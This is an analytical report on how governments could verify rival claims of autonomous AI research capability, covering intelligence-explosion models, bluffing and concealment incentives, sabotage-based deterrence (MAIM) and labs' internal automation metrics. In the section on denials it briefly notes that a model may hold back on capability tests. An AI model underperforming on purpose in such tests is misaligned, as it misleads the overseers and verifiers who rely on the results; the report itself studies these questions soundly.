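# How states could verify rival claims of autonomous AI research capability

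## What is being claimed, and what a check must establish

Verifying an AI research capability means finding out, from the outside, whether a government or company has an AI system that can do AI research with little or no human help. Suppose a state announces that a system at its national laboratory chooses research questions, runs the experiments, checks the results and uses them to build its own successor, and that no human researcher has stepped in for a month. Officials in a rival state must decide whether to believe this based on a press release, some charts and a video. They have no access to the system, and their scientists disagree about whether anyone could have built one yet.

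The case is invented, but people in the industry already describe the capability as close. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. One premise of the letter was that their employers were close to fully automating AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined that premise and found it uncertain but empirically supported.

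In this report, the claimant is the state or laboratory whose capability is in question, whether it asserts or denies that capability. The verifier is whoever tries to establish the truth. The dispute is over an automated research agent, an AI system that carries out AI research tasks from a goal to a checked result with little or no human help.

### The model and the work it would do

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of learned numbers stored in files. Training sets those numbers, and inference is the use of the trained model, for instance to answer a question. An agent is a model that runs inference repeatedly with access to tools, such as a code editor and chips for experiments, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. All of this needs compute, meaning AI chips and the calculations done on them, which engineers measure in chips, chip-hours or operations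 (FLOP).

No claimant will agree to the simplest check, which is to give the rival's scientists a copy of the weights to try. The rival would then have the model. For a research agent, that loss would be worse than usual. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, point out that a thief could use stolen AI software to build still stronger systems without first assembling a skilled research workforce. Even with the weights, the rival could find out only what one copy can do, not how many copies the claimant runs or what work it gives them.

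"AI research" also covers several kinds of work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including the code and data), running them, and analysing the results. AI systems became good at these stages unevenly. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed workshop on automating AI research with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), ranks the tasks from engineering at the lowest level, through conducting experiments and then ideas, to strategy and leadership at the highest. Toner, Beers and colleagues knew of no benchmarks, or standard tests, for the top two levels. They also warned that outsiders may see little evidence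 of progress at those levels until shortly before full automation.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports an experiment from that summer that illustrates the difference between the rungs. Researchers gave leading agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, then had the papers' original authors grade the output. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers outright. Among other faults, the agents misjudged what counts as publishable and failed to back out of dead ends. Two papers is a tiny sample and the agents have successors by now, so this is weak evidence about what is possible today. But it shows how a claimant could honestly demonstrate impressive engineering and still lack the research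 capability it announced.

### Why a rival would care

An AI model can be copied as many times as there are chips to run it, whereas each human researcher takes years to train. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, roughly estimates how much work those copies could do. It estimates that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day. The paper allows a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the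 few thousand human researchers whom leading companies employ. The calculation assumes that an expert-level agent would cost about as much to run as today's models do, which nobody can know yet.

Sheer numbers are half of the argument. The other half is feedback: the automated workforce improves the software, better software means more or better automated researchers, and these improve the software again. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues borrow a standard model from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of effective research labour. Then

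dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour adds and β how steeply ideas get harder as the field advances. Under full automation E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β, the "returns to research effort", is above 1. Below 1 it fades.

The paper uses 2025 estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If values like these held and nothing else limited progress, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

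The argument depends heavily on r, and for two of the three subfields the 90% range for r extends well below 1. The historical data also come from years in which compute was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips, in which case r is lower than it looks. Other gaps in the data have the opposite effect, since most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. The paper also lists other constraints on the pace of progress: experiments need compute, useful data may run short, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more however skilled the researchers are.

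Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the loop already is. They measure capability on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their back-of-the-envelope figure for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9% and rising, so the loop was probably still too weak to sustain acceleration in September 2026. But the inputs are so rough that the gap between 9% and 15% offers limited comfort, and Chan, Winter and colleagues cite the same work as a sign that newer systems are approaching the threshold. The two papers hardly disagree about how strong the loop is now.

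The real disagreement is about what comes next, and the CSET workshop exposed how deep it goes. Toner and colleagues describe four pictures that participants had in mind:

- Explosion: AI takes over a growing share of the work, each gain makes the next one easier, and bottlenecks give way as they appear.
- Fizzle: automation spreads just as far, but the extra research yields too little to keep the gains compounding, and capabilities level off.
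- Amdahl's law, after a rule in computer science: the parts of research that AI cannot do set the pace for the whole.
- Expanding pie: progress may be very fast, but it keeps demanding new kinds of contribution that only people can make.

The workshop found that data may not show in advance which camp is right, because each can explain contrary evidence in its own terms. When a model struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic saw a limit on its general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress blamed clumsy software around the model that a better tool would soon fix. People's views also seem to depend on where they work. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, out of 182 people invited, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of leading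 laboratories. The split is suggestive at best because so few of those invited took part.

A rival government could have reason to worry before the theory is settled. If the loop is strong, a claimant's lead of a few months could grow to years, measured at today's rate of progress, before anyone catches up. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that the checks states place on one another work only while no actor can vastly out-think the rest, and that a modest lead in military research or operations could become decisive, for example in cyberspace. The workshop participants broadly agreed that such scenarios are possible but disagreed widely about how likely they are.

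### Four propositions inside one announcement

The phrase "our AI does AI research by itself" can mean several things, and the field's own vocabulary does not help. Cunningham and colleagues note that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a technology that contributes to its own progress, which describes most technologies, to one that has fully automated it. A verifier should break the announcement into statements that evidence can bear on:

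1. The system can do specified research tasks.
2. It does them without hidden human help.
3. The claimant is using it at scale.
4. Its use speeds up the claimant's progress.

All four are positive claims, statements that something exists or is happening, which a successful test can support.

The first proposition is the easiest to test, but the test's value depends on which tasks are chosen. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, where standards can be laxer than for the main programme. Comparing that paper with the two rejected ones shows that "research" covers too wide a range of ability, so a claim worth testing must specify the level of capability.

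Output alone cannot settle the second proposition, because a finished paper looks the same whether or not people helped the AI produce it. Someone may have restarted a stalled run, rewritten the question until the agent could handle it, or discarded forty-nine bad results and shown the fiftieth. Some help, such as choosing suitable tasks, is so ordinary that a claimant might not think of it as help. One researcher at the CSET workshop reported that AI models finished in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, on tasks he had chosen well. Toner and colleagues decided not to separate cleanly the places where AI assists people from those where it replaces them, which is reasonable in a survey of trends. A verifier facing a claim of autonomy must make that distinction, and needs evidence of who gave which instructions during the process, and when.

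Use at scale is a fact about an organisation. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automatability, where AI could match human researchers at equal cost, from automation, where it has actually taken over the work. Slow adoption or regulation can delay automation for years after it becomes possible. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose measuring automatability with test results, and automation with researchers' use of their time, headcount, how compute is divided between uses, and the share of spending that goes to capital rather than staff. Laboratories have begun to publish figures on automation. Anthropic, for example, stated that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026. Chips matter more for claims of use at scale than for any other claim. By the arithmetic above, a claimant with a hundredth of OpenAI's capacity could run the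 equivalent of about 200,000 researchers, while one with a single rack of machines might have an impressive demonstration but almost no AI workforce.

The fourth proposition is the one that matters strategically, and it is the hardest to establish. Doing so requires a measure of progress, a baseline from before the agents were in use, and a way to separate their contribution from that of new chips, data and staff. The answer is unclear even for the most closely watched companies. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Specialists with published models to test disagree, so a foreign government working from a press release will struggle to judge such a claim.

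Establishing one of these propositions does not necessarily establish the others. A system might pass every task unaided but sit idle for lack of chips. The fourth proposition can also be true when the second is false, since a laboratory whose people and agents work closely together might be pulling ahead quickly even if its claim of full autonomy is false. A verifier who catches the claimant hiding human help may therefore still face a rival whose research is accelerating.

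### The denial

In the reverse case, the rival suspects that the laboratory has an automated research agent, and the claimant denies it. This denial is a negative claim, a statement that a capability or activity does not exist. One good demonstration supports a claim that a system exists, but no single test can establish a negative claim, because it covers every model the claimant has trained and every site where it might run one, including those the rival has never heard of. An inspector who tests one model and finds it mediocre has not shown that the claimant lacks a better one.

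AI makes the general difficulty worse because companies use new models internally before they release them, and a research agent can be useful to its developer without ever having a customer. In interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of 25 researchers expected systems with advanced coding or research skills to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether laboratories would release models that speed up AI research, half expected the models to stay internal and a fifth expected release. Toner and colleagues describe a possible outcome in which AI research accelerates greatly in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to act outside the company.

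A government may also sincerely deny a capability that exists because it does not know what companies on its own territory have built. Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the American and British AI institutes had no way to track systems that companies used only in their own research. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues still found that mandatory reporting rules either covered this internal use inadequately or did not specify what companies should report.

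An honest and well-checked denial in March may be false by the autumn, because AI capabilities can change quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues read data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as showing that the length of task AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. Developers can also improve an existing model with further training, without starting again.

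The denial is easier to verify when split into the same four parts. "We have no model that could do this" is close to hopeless to verify, because failure in a test may reflect a poor test or a model holding back. "We are not running research agents on more than a stated number of chips" is easier to check, because large-scale use needs a great deal of hardware and electricity, which outsiders can at least look for. A verifier negotiating the wording of a denial should push for the narrower statement, even though it would not rule out a small, idle capability.

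### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can wrongly conclude that a capability exists, typically because it believed a bluff but sometimes because it disbelieved an honest denial. It can also fail to detect a capability that does exist.

A state that believes a bluff may rush its own automation and skimp on oversight to catch up with a programme that never existed, or make concessions in a negotiation to a rival with nothing behind its claim. Worse, a successful bluff creates the prospect of a decisive lead, which Chan, Winter and colleagues warn could give rivals a reason to take or threaten preemptive action. The bluffer could then be attacked over a system it never had.

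If a check misses a real capability, the verifier's state goes on preparing for ordinary progress while the claimant's lead compounds, and it learns the truth when it can do least about it. The harm depends again on the disputed feedback, and on how readily skill at AI research carries over to other fields. Some of the CSET participants thought that systems would need much new data and slow trial and error before they could do much outside AI laboratories. If so, a state that missed the start would still have some time to respond.

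A verifier who demands more proof falls for fewer bluffs but misses more hidden programmes. How much proof to demand depends on what the verifier's state intends to do. Let p be the probability that the capability exists, M the harm from missing it, and B the harm from acting against a capability that does not exist. If the response would work, it is worth making when pM is greater than (1−p)B, or equivalently when p exceeds B/(B+M). Hardening computer networks and gathering more intelligence do little harm if the capability does not exist. If missing the capability would do nine times as much harm, a probability of just over 10% justifies them. A strike on a data centre that was only running an ordinary chatbot could do as much harm as the danger it was meant to avert, in which case the probability would have to be above one half.

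## Why governments and laboratories exaggerate or conceal

A claimant usually knows whether it has an automated research agent, so the simplest check would be to ask. The political scientist James Fearon worked out why the answer may be worthless while studying the causes of war. War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational governments should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines what prevents them from doing so.

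Suppose two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both put their chance of winning at one half, each expects $30 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fully rational governments with the same information would agree on the odds, so on Fearon's account their disagreement must come from private information about their own forces or resolve. Sharing that information would remove the disagreement, but each government has a reason to mislead because it also wants a better deal. It may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions, or hide its strength if disclosure would expose it to attack, spoil a surprise or make it look like the aggressor.

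These incentives also make true statements hard to believe. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the warning had little effect in Berlin, where officials expected Russia to bluster whatever it intended to do. In 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win a war with Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe an announcement about the quality of the Japanese army, and a convincing explanation of how Japan meant to win would have given the plan away. A laboratory with a working research agent is in much the same position, since its most convincing proof would require revealing the weights or the method.

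A motive to mislead is poor evidence that a government or laboratory is misleading anyone. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later article on Fearon's theory, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Similarly, nearly every government or laboratory that makes a claim about AI has a reason to distort the truth, even if its claim is accurate.

### What a government weighs

A government that seems to be ahead in automating AI research may deter a rival from challenging it and get better terms in talks about limits on AI. It may also gain prestige and attract researchers and investment. The reasons for silence are at least as strong. Thieves can learn from an announcement where to look, and competitors can learn that AI research can be automated. A rival may also speed up its own work. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International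 Technology Races*, recall that the United States pressed on with the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

Governments may also conceal their capabilities for fear of attack. The newsletter *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a paper on American AI strategy by the research organisation RAND. One of the seven strategies the paper describes would have the United States halt its own most advanced development above set thresholds, and prevent or if necessary destroy foreign programmes. RAND recommends keeping many options open rather than adopting this one, but a foreign government that reads about it has a new reason to keep quiet.

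In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a secret weapon or sensor in peacetime when the capability can potentially be duplicated and when the rival's ability to find a countermeasure is in doubt. Their earlier *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) gives examples of both choices. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but concealed this, fearing that the Soviets would make the boats quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets did make them quieter, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the capability. In 1983 the Reagan administration released its intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist the expensive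 overhaul needed to defeat it.

A state can also show what a system does and hide how it works. In the 1980s, according to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real while apparently feeding them false details of the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes's review of their article, *Article Review 145* (2020), recommends this mixture and warns that appearances can mislead. Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles and antennae on deck, while American ships kept better weapons out of sight in the hull. Charts and videos can similarly make an AI system look more capable than it is.

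A research agent does not fit Green and Long's test well. A method for tracking submarines may stop working once the other side understands it, but an agent writes code just as well after a rival learns that it exists. Disclosure instead puts the programme around the agent at risk, because rivals can respond by stealing the weights, cutting off the supply of chips, sabotaging the site or speeding up their own work. A government that expects those responses to be slow or weak can boast with little risk, but one that is only a few months ahead and has poor security probably cannot. A government with no agent has no agent weights to steal, so the risk of theft restrains honest claimants more than bluffers.

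### Companies and their several audiences

A company has some of the same motives as a state, but it answers to more people. Investors prefer to fund the laboratory they think is ahead, and researchers prefer to join it, so a company benefits from sounding close to automating research. A regulator who hears the same claim may demand tests or restrict how the company uses the system internally. The company may therefore describe the same system as a researcher when it raises money and as a coding assistant when it reports to the authorities. Both descriptions can be true, because "AI research" covers many kinds of work.

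Companies face different penalties for misleading investors and regulators. Securities law sometimes punishes false statements to investors. In March 2024 two investment firms, Delphia of Toronto and Global Predictions of San Francisco, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. Understating capabilities to a regulator is often safer because the reporting rules on internal use have gaps. A verifier should compare what a company tells each audience and give more weight to statements that hurt the company with that audience.

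A laboratory's published figures also need to be read with its incentives in mind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and adds that AI cannot yet design its own successor unaided. These caveats deserve some credit because they could disappoint investors, but less if the company was trying to reassure regulators, who would find a smaller figure less alarming.

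A company's sales talk can also create problems for its government, because foreign officials may read it as a statement of national capability even if that government knows no more about the system than they do.

### What an announcement is worth

Fearon shows formally that a costless announcement conveys no information. In his model, one state says what it would fight for, and the other then decides how much to demand. If some statement led to smaller demands, a weak state would make it as readily as a strong one, so the listener has to ignore it. A statement is informative only if it is a costly signal, one that would cost a bluffer more than an honest claimant. Let G be the gain from being believed, h the cost to an honest claimant and c the cost to a bluffer. If h < G < c, only the honest claimant gains by making the statement, so the listener can believe it.

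An expensive signal does not necessarily show that a claim is true. Fearon's examples of costly signals include building weapons, mobilising troops and making a public commitment that will embarrass a leader at home if it proves false. A large data centre is the nearest equivalent to building weapons, but it costs the same whether or not its owner has a research agent, and a bluffer can use the chips for something else. A promise to pass a stated test on a stated date, before judges the claimant did not choose, better distinguishes an honest claimant from a bluffer, because only the bluffer expects to fail. Costly signals can also be dangerous because, as Fearon points out, steps such as mobilising an army often convince a rival by creating a real risk of war.

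Most announcements are some evidence of capability, but not proof. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has the capability, and that a state would announce it with probability 0.6 if it had it and 0.2 if it didn't. Out of 1,000 such states, 60 of the 100 with the capability would announce it, and so would 180 of the 900 without it. Only 60 of the 240 announcements would be true, so an announcement raises the verifier's estimate to 25%. Of the 760 silent states, 40 would have the capability, so silence lowers the estimate to about 5%.

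The ratio of the two probabilities, 0.6 to 0.2, is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 3. The ratio shrinks as bluffing gets cheaper and more states try it:

| Chance that a state without the capability announces it | Belief after an announcement | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 5% |
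| 0.4 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, bluffers announce as often as honest claimants do, so the verifier learns nothing from an announcement. The probability in the second row is high enough to justify the inexpensive precautions of the previous section, which needed just above 10%, but far below the one half needed for a strike. In a real case the probabilities would be guesses, and officials could argue about them for a long time. But to write them down, someone who finds an announcement impressive has to estimate how often a bluffer would have made it.

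### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. In November 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. The earlier achievements were real and made this boast easier to believe, and because the country was so closed, he ran little immediate risk of being exposed.

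American agencies had very little evidence for estimating the size of the Soviet ICBM force. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), their 1960 forecasts of Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 were 50 from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force. The Air Force also stood to operate many of the American missiles bought in response, so the verifying side had its own interest in the result. By 6 September 1961 the official estimate was 50 to 100 launchers, and a memorandum of that date in the State Department's published records calls it probably too high. Individual estimates still ranged from "a few" to 125.

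Later that month the intelligence agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to 10 to 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department has published. Analysts now had much firmer information, including photographs from the first American reconnaissance satellites. The CIA's forecast from the year before had been six to fifteen times too high.

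Khrushchev's boast about Soviet missiles won him about two years of exaggerated respect but hurt the Soviet Union in the longer run. An account published by the Naval Submarine League lists the spurious missile gap, along with Sputnik and Khrushchev's own pronouncements, among the things that sped up American weapons production. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made it clear in a speech that American nuclear forces were stronger. By then the Soviet Union faced a larger American arsenal, partly because of its own claims.

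The comparison with AI is imperfect because a photograph of a data centre cannot show whether the software inside can do research. Missile launchers are large and fixed, so photographs mostly settled that dispute once cameras could reach them.

### Iraq before 2003

Iraq's government needed to convince the UN Security Council that it had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so that the Council would lift sanctions. But it also had reason to let Iran, which it had fought from 1980 to 1988, go on fearing such weapons. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq probably held 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. UN inspectors returned that November and found no stockpile, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared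 chemical stockpile in 1991, and found no credible sign that it had resumed production.

Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond if he kept inspectors out. This is the usual explanation for Iraq's ambiguity about its weapons, and it fits Fearon's theory well, but it comes from a prisoner explaining his own defeat. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), argues from Iraqi records that deliberate ambiguity explains less than people think. The regime had lied to inspectors in the early 1990s and then struggled to decide how much to admit, because each admission confirmed that it had cheated.

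By 2002 Iraq's denials carried almost no information, because other governments expected Iraq to deny having banned weapons whether it had them or not. A laboratory with a record of misleading statements would have about as much trouble getting an honest denial believed. Opening every site might persuade a verifier, but the information that proves compliance can also expose secrets or weaknesses, a problem security officials call the transparency-security tradeoff.

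### Whether better information always helps

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which accurate information can cause an arms race instead of preventing one. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams.

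For two teams that regard a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster (e = 1), with μ = 2, the model's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The risk is one third if each team knows only its own capability, and five twelfths if both teams know both capabilities. The last increase comes from close races. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, so two nearly level teams take almost no precautions.

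The ranking depends on the numbers, as Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge. With e and μ both at 0.5, public knowledge gives a risk of 67% and private knowledge 78%. A more serious objection is that the better score always wins in this model, whereas luck matters in real research. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore gave the weaker side a chance. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

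e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where this e is the mathematical constant, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. When m is very large the model behaves like the earlier one. When m is lower, public information is safer than private information, because the benefit of discovering that the two sides are far apart, and can relax, outweighs the danger of discovering that they are close.

The value of disclosure depends partly on the feedback loop discussed earlier. If automated research turns a lead of weeks into a lead of years, m is high and disclosure between near-equals could be dangerous. If ideas get harder to find and luck plays a large part, disclosure should calm the race. Both models also compare accurate knowledge with acknowledged ignorance, but in practice the alternative to a checked claim is usually an unchecked boast. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state which overestimates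 its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. The missile gap was a case of this. A verifier can also check only how many chips run research agents, without publishing a full ranking.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) want rivals to see much more of each other's AI work. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, should expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, missiles. One trigger is "intelligence recursion", their name for fully autonomous AI research and development. The capability in dispute here is therefore grounds for sabotage under MAIM, so rivals have to be able to tell when someone is using it.

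Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could verify rivals' claims about autonomous AI research capability. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he points out that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost far less than its American counterparts, partly because of better algorithms. A stockpile of chips meant for an ordinary national cloud service might still provoke an attack. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, that there is no clear line between spying on a project and stealing from it, and that a state that fears sabotage will spread false information to seem further behind than it is.

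In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Their proposal at least adds talks about red lines, graduated responses and verification. Another critic, David Abecassis, argued that recursion might finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that the most advanced development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to hide. These are fair points about whether a rival could find and disrupt a known site. They are less helpful for identifying what a site is doing, since a building full of research agents may look from outside like one full of chatbots. A government would also have to notice the start of the recursion to benefit from months of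 warning.

The threat of sabotage would also change what claimants say. In the example above, suppose fear of attack cuts the chance that a state with the capability announces it from 0.6 to 0.1. The threat would silence some bluffers too, but they have no valuable project to lose, so this example keeps their chance of claiming the capability at 0.2. An announcement then lowers the verifier's belief that the state has the capability from 10% to about 5%, and silence raises it to 11%. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will push states towards mutual transparency. That would require rivals to treat disclosed projects better than ones they discover themselves.

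## How laboratories measure the automation of their own research

Claims that AI is taking over a laboratory's research usually start with the laboratory's own records: how long its agents ran, what they worked on, how they scored on tests, and how much staff think the agents helped. OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed figures of this kind in September 2026, and Anthropic had released a set of test results in June. Each company chose what to measure and publish, but the figures are specific enough for an outsider to ask how many could also be true of a laboratory with no automated research agent.

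### OpenAI's research intern

In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in *Research acceleration* (2026) it announced that it had succeeded. OpenAI uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wrote this definition and judged the result itself, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had met the goal "according to its own metrics".

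The definition is a bigger problem for a verifier than the self-grading. It sets no success rate, so a system that finished one multi-day task in ten might qualify. It also assumes human direction. Even if the announcement is accurate, OpenAI has not claimed to have an automated research agent. Its target for a more capable "automated AI researcher" is March 2028.

Most of the supporting evidence concerns how much agents are used. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Assuming an eight-hour workday, that is about 25 hours of agent running time per human workday, or roughly one agent per researcher running around the clock. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than humans worked.

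Running time is a poor measure of work done. An agent that runs for six hours adds six hours to the total whether its idea is hopeless or good. A researcher who gives the same problem to four agents and keeps the best answer quadruples the total. Running time can also understate what agents contribute, because an agent may write in ten minutes what would take a person all day.

OpenAI also reported that its median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of inference per day at the prices outside customers pay, and that the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Given the gap between the two figures, a small group of heavy users probably accounts for much of the total. The figures show that agents have become part of daily work, but a laboratory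 could spend just as much on agents that needed constant correction.

The most useful finding for judging autonomy is how often humans intervened. OpenAI used an automated classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be anything from a one-word answer to a question to a complete change of approach, and a six-month average may hide improvement towards the end. Still, in the same document that announced success on a goal including tasks of several days, OpenAI reported that its agents usually needed help with a day's work.

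OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which can inflate the success rate. For example, if 60 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 75%. The true rate would be 60% if all the unclear tasks were failures. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and presumably learn to delegate the ones that agents do well.

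Some of the more persuasive evidence comes from changes in researchers' habits that nobody is likely to have arranged to impress outsiders. Researchers now post less often in one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for struggling experimenters. These changes suggest that agents have taken over much of the troubleshooting, though troubleshooting is very different from choosing a research question. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share, and the company says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

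### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's share of the research work, which counts of hours and dollars don't measure. It also covers how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its compute. The paper's R&D Automation Index grades work by level of automation, on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At AL0, AI has no involvement. At the next levels, it assists or collaborates with people. At AL4, it does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise, and at AL5 it works with no human involvement.

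A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, workplace chat and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then investigated how each kind of task gets done and how much of it AI does. A separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

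The 26% figure for August mentioned earlier comes from this index and is the share of the work that Claude "leads", up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above. None of the work measured had reached AL5, so people still gave the instructions and supervised the result even where Claude led. For that quarter of the work, Claude may come close to an automated research agent, which can have a little human help. But a system that leads 26% of an organisation's tasks cannot necessarily take a research project from beginning to end, because the other 74% may include the decisions on which everything else depends.

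The percentage also depends on how one weights the tasks. If AI leads 26 of a laboratory's 100 kinds of task, but those 26 take up only a tenth of the staff's time, AI leads 26% of the work when every kind of task counts equally and 10% when tasks are weighted by staff time. Weighting by staff time also gives a task less weight as AI takes it over, because people stop spending time on it. A verifier should ask for the index under several weightings and be wary if the headline figure holds up under only one.

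Using Claude to grade Claude saves people from grading 15,000 tasks, but small errors can change the result a lot. If AI leads 20% of the work and the grader wrongly counts one in ten of the other tasks as AI-led, the index would read 28%. Independent experts could check for such errors by regrading a random sample from the original records. They would also need to consider what the records leave out. Agents leave extensive logs, but senior researchers may settle a project's direction in conversation, so written records could miss some of the most important human work.

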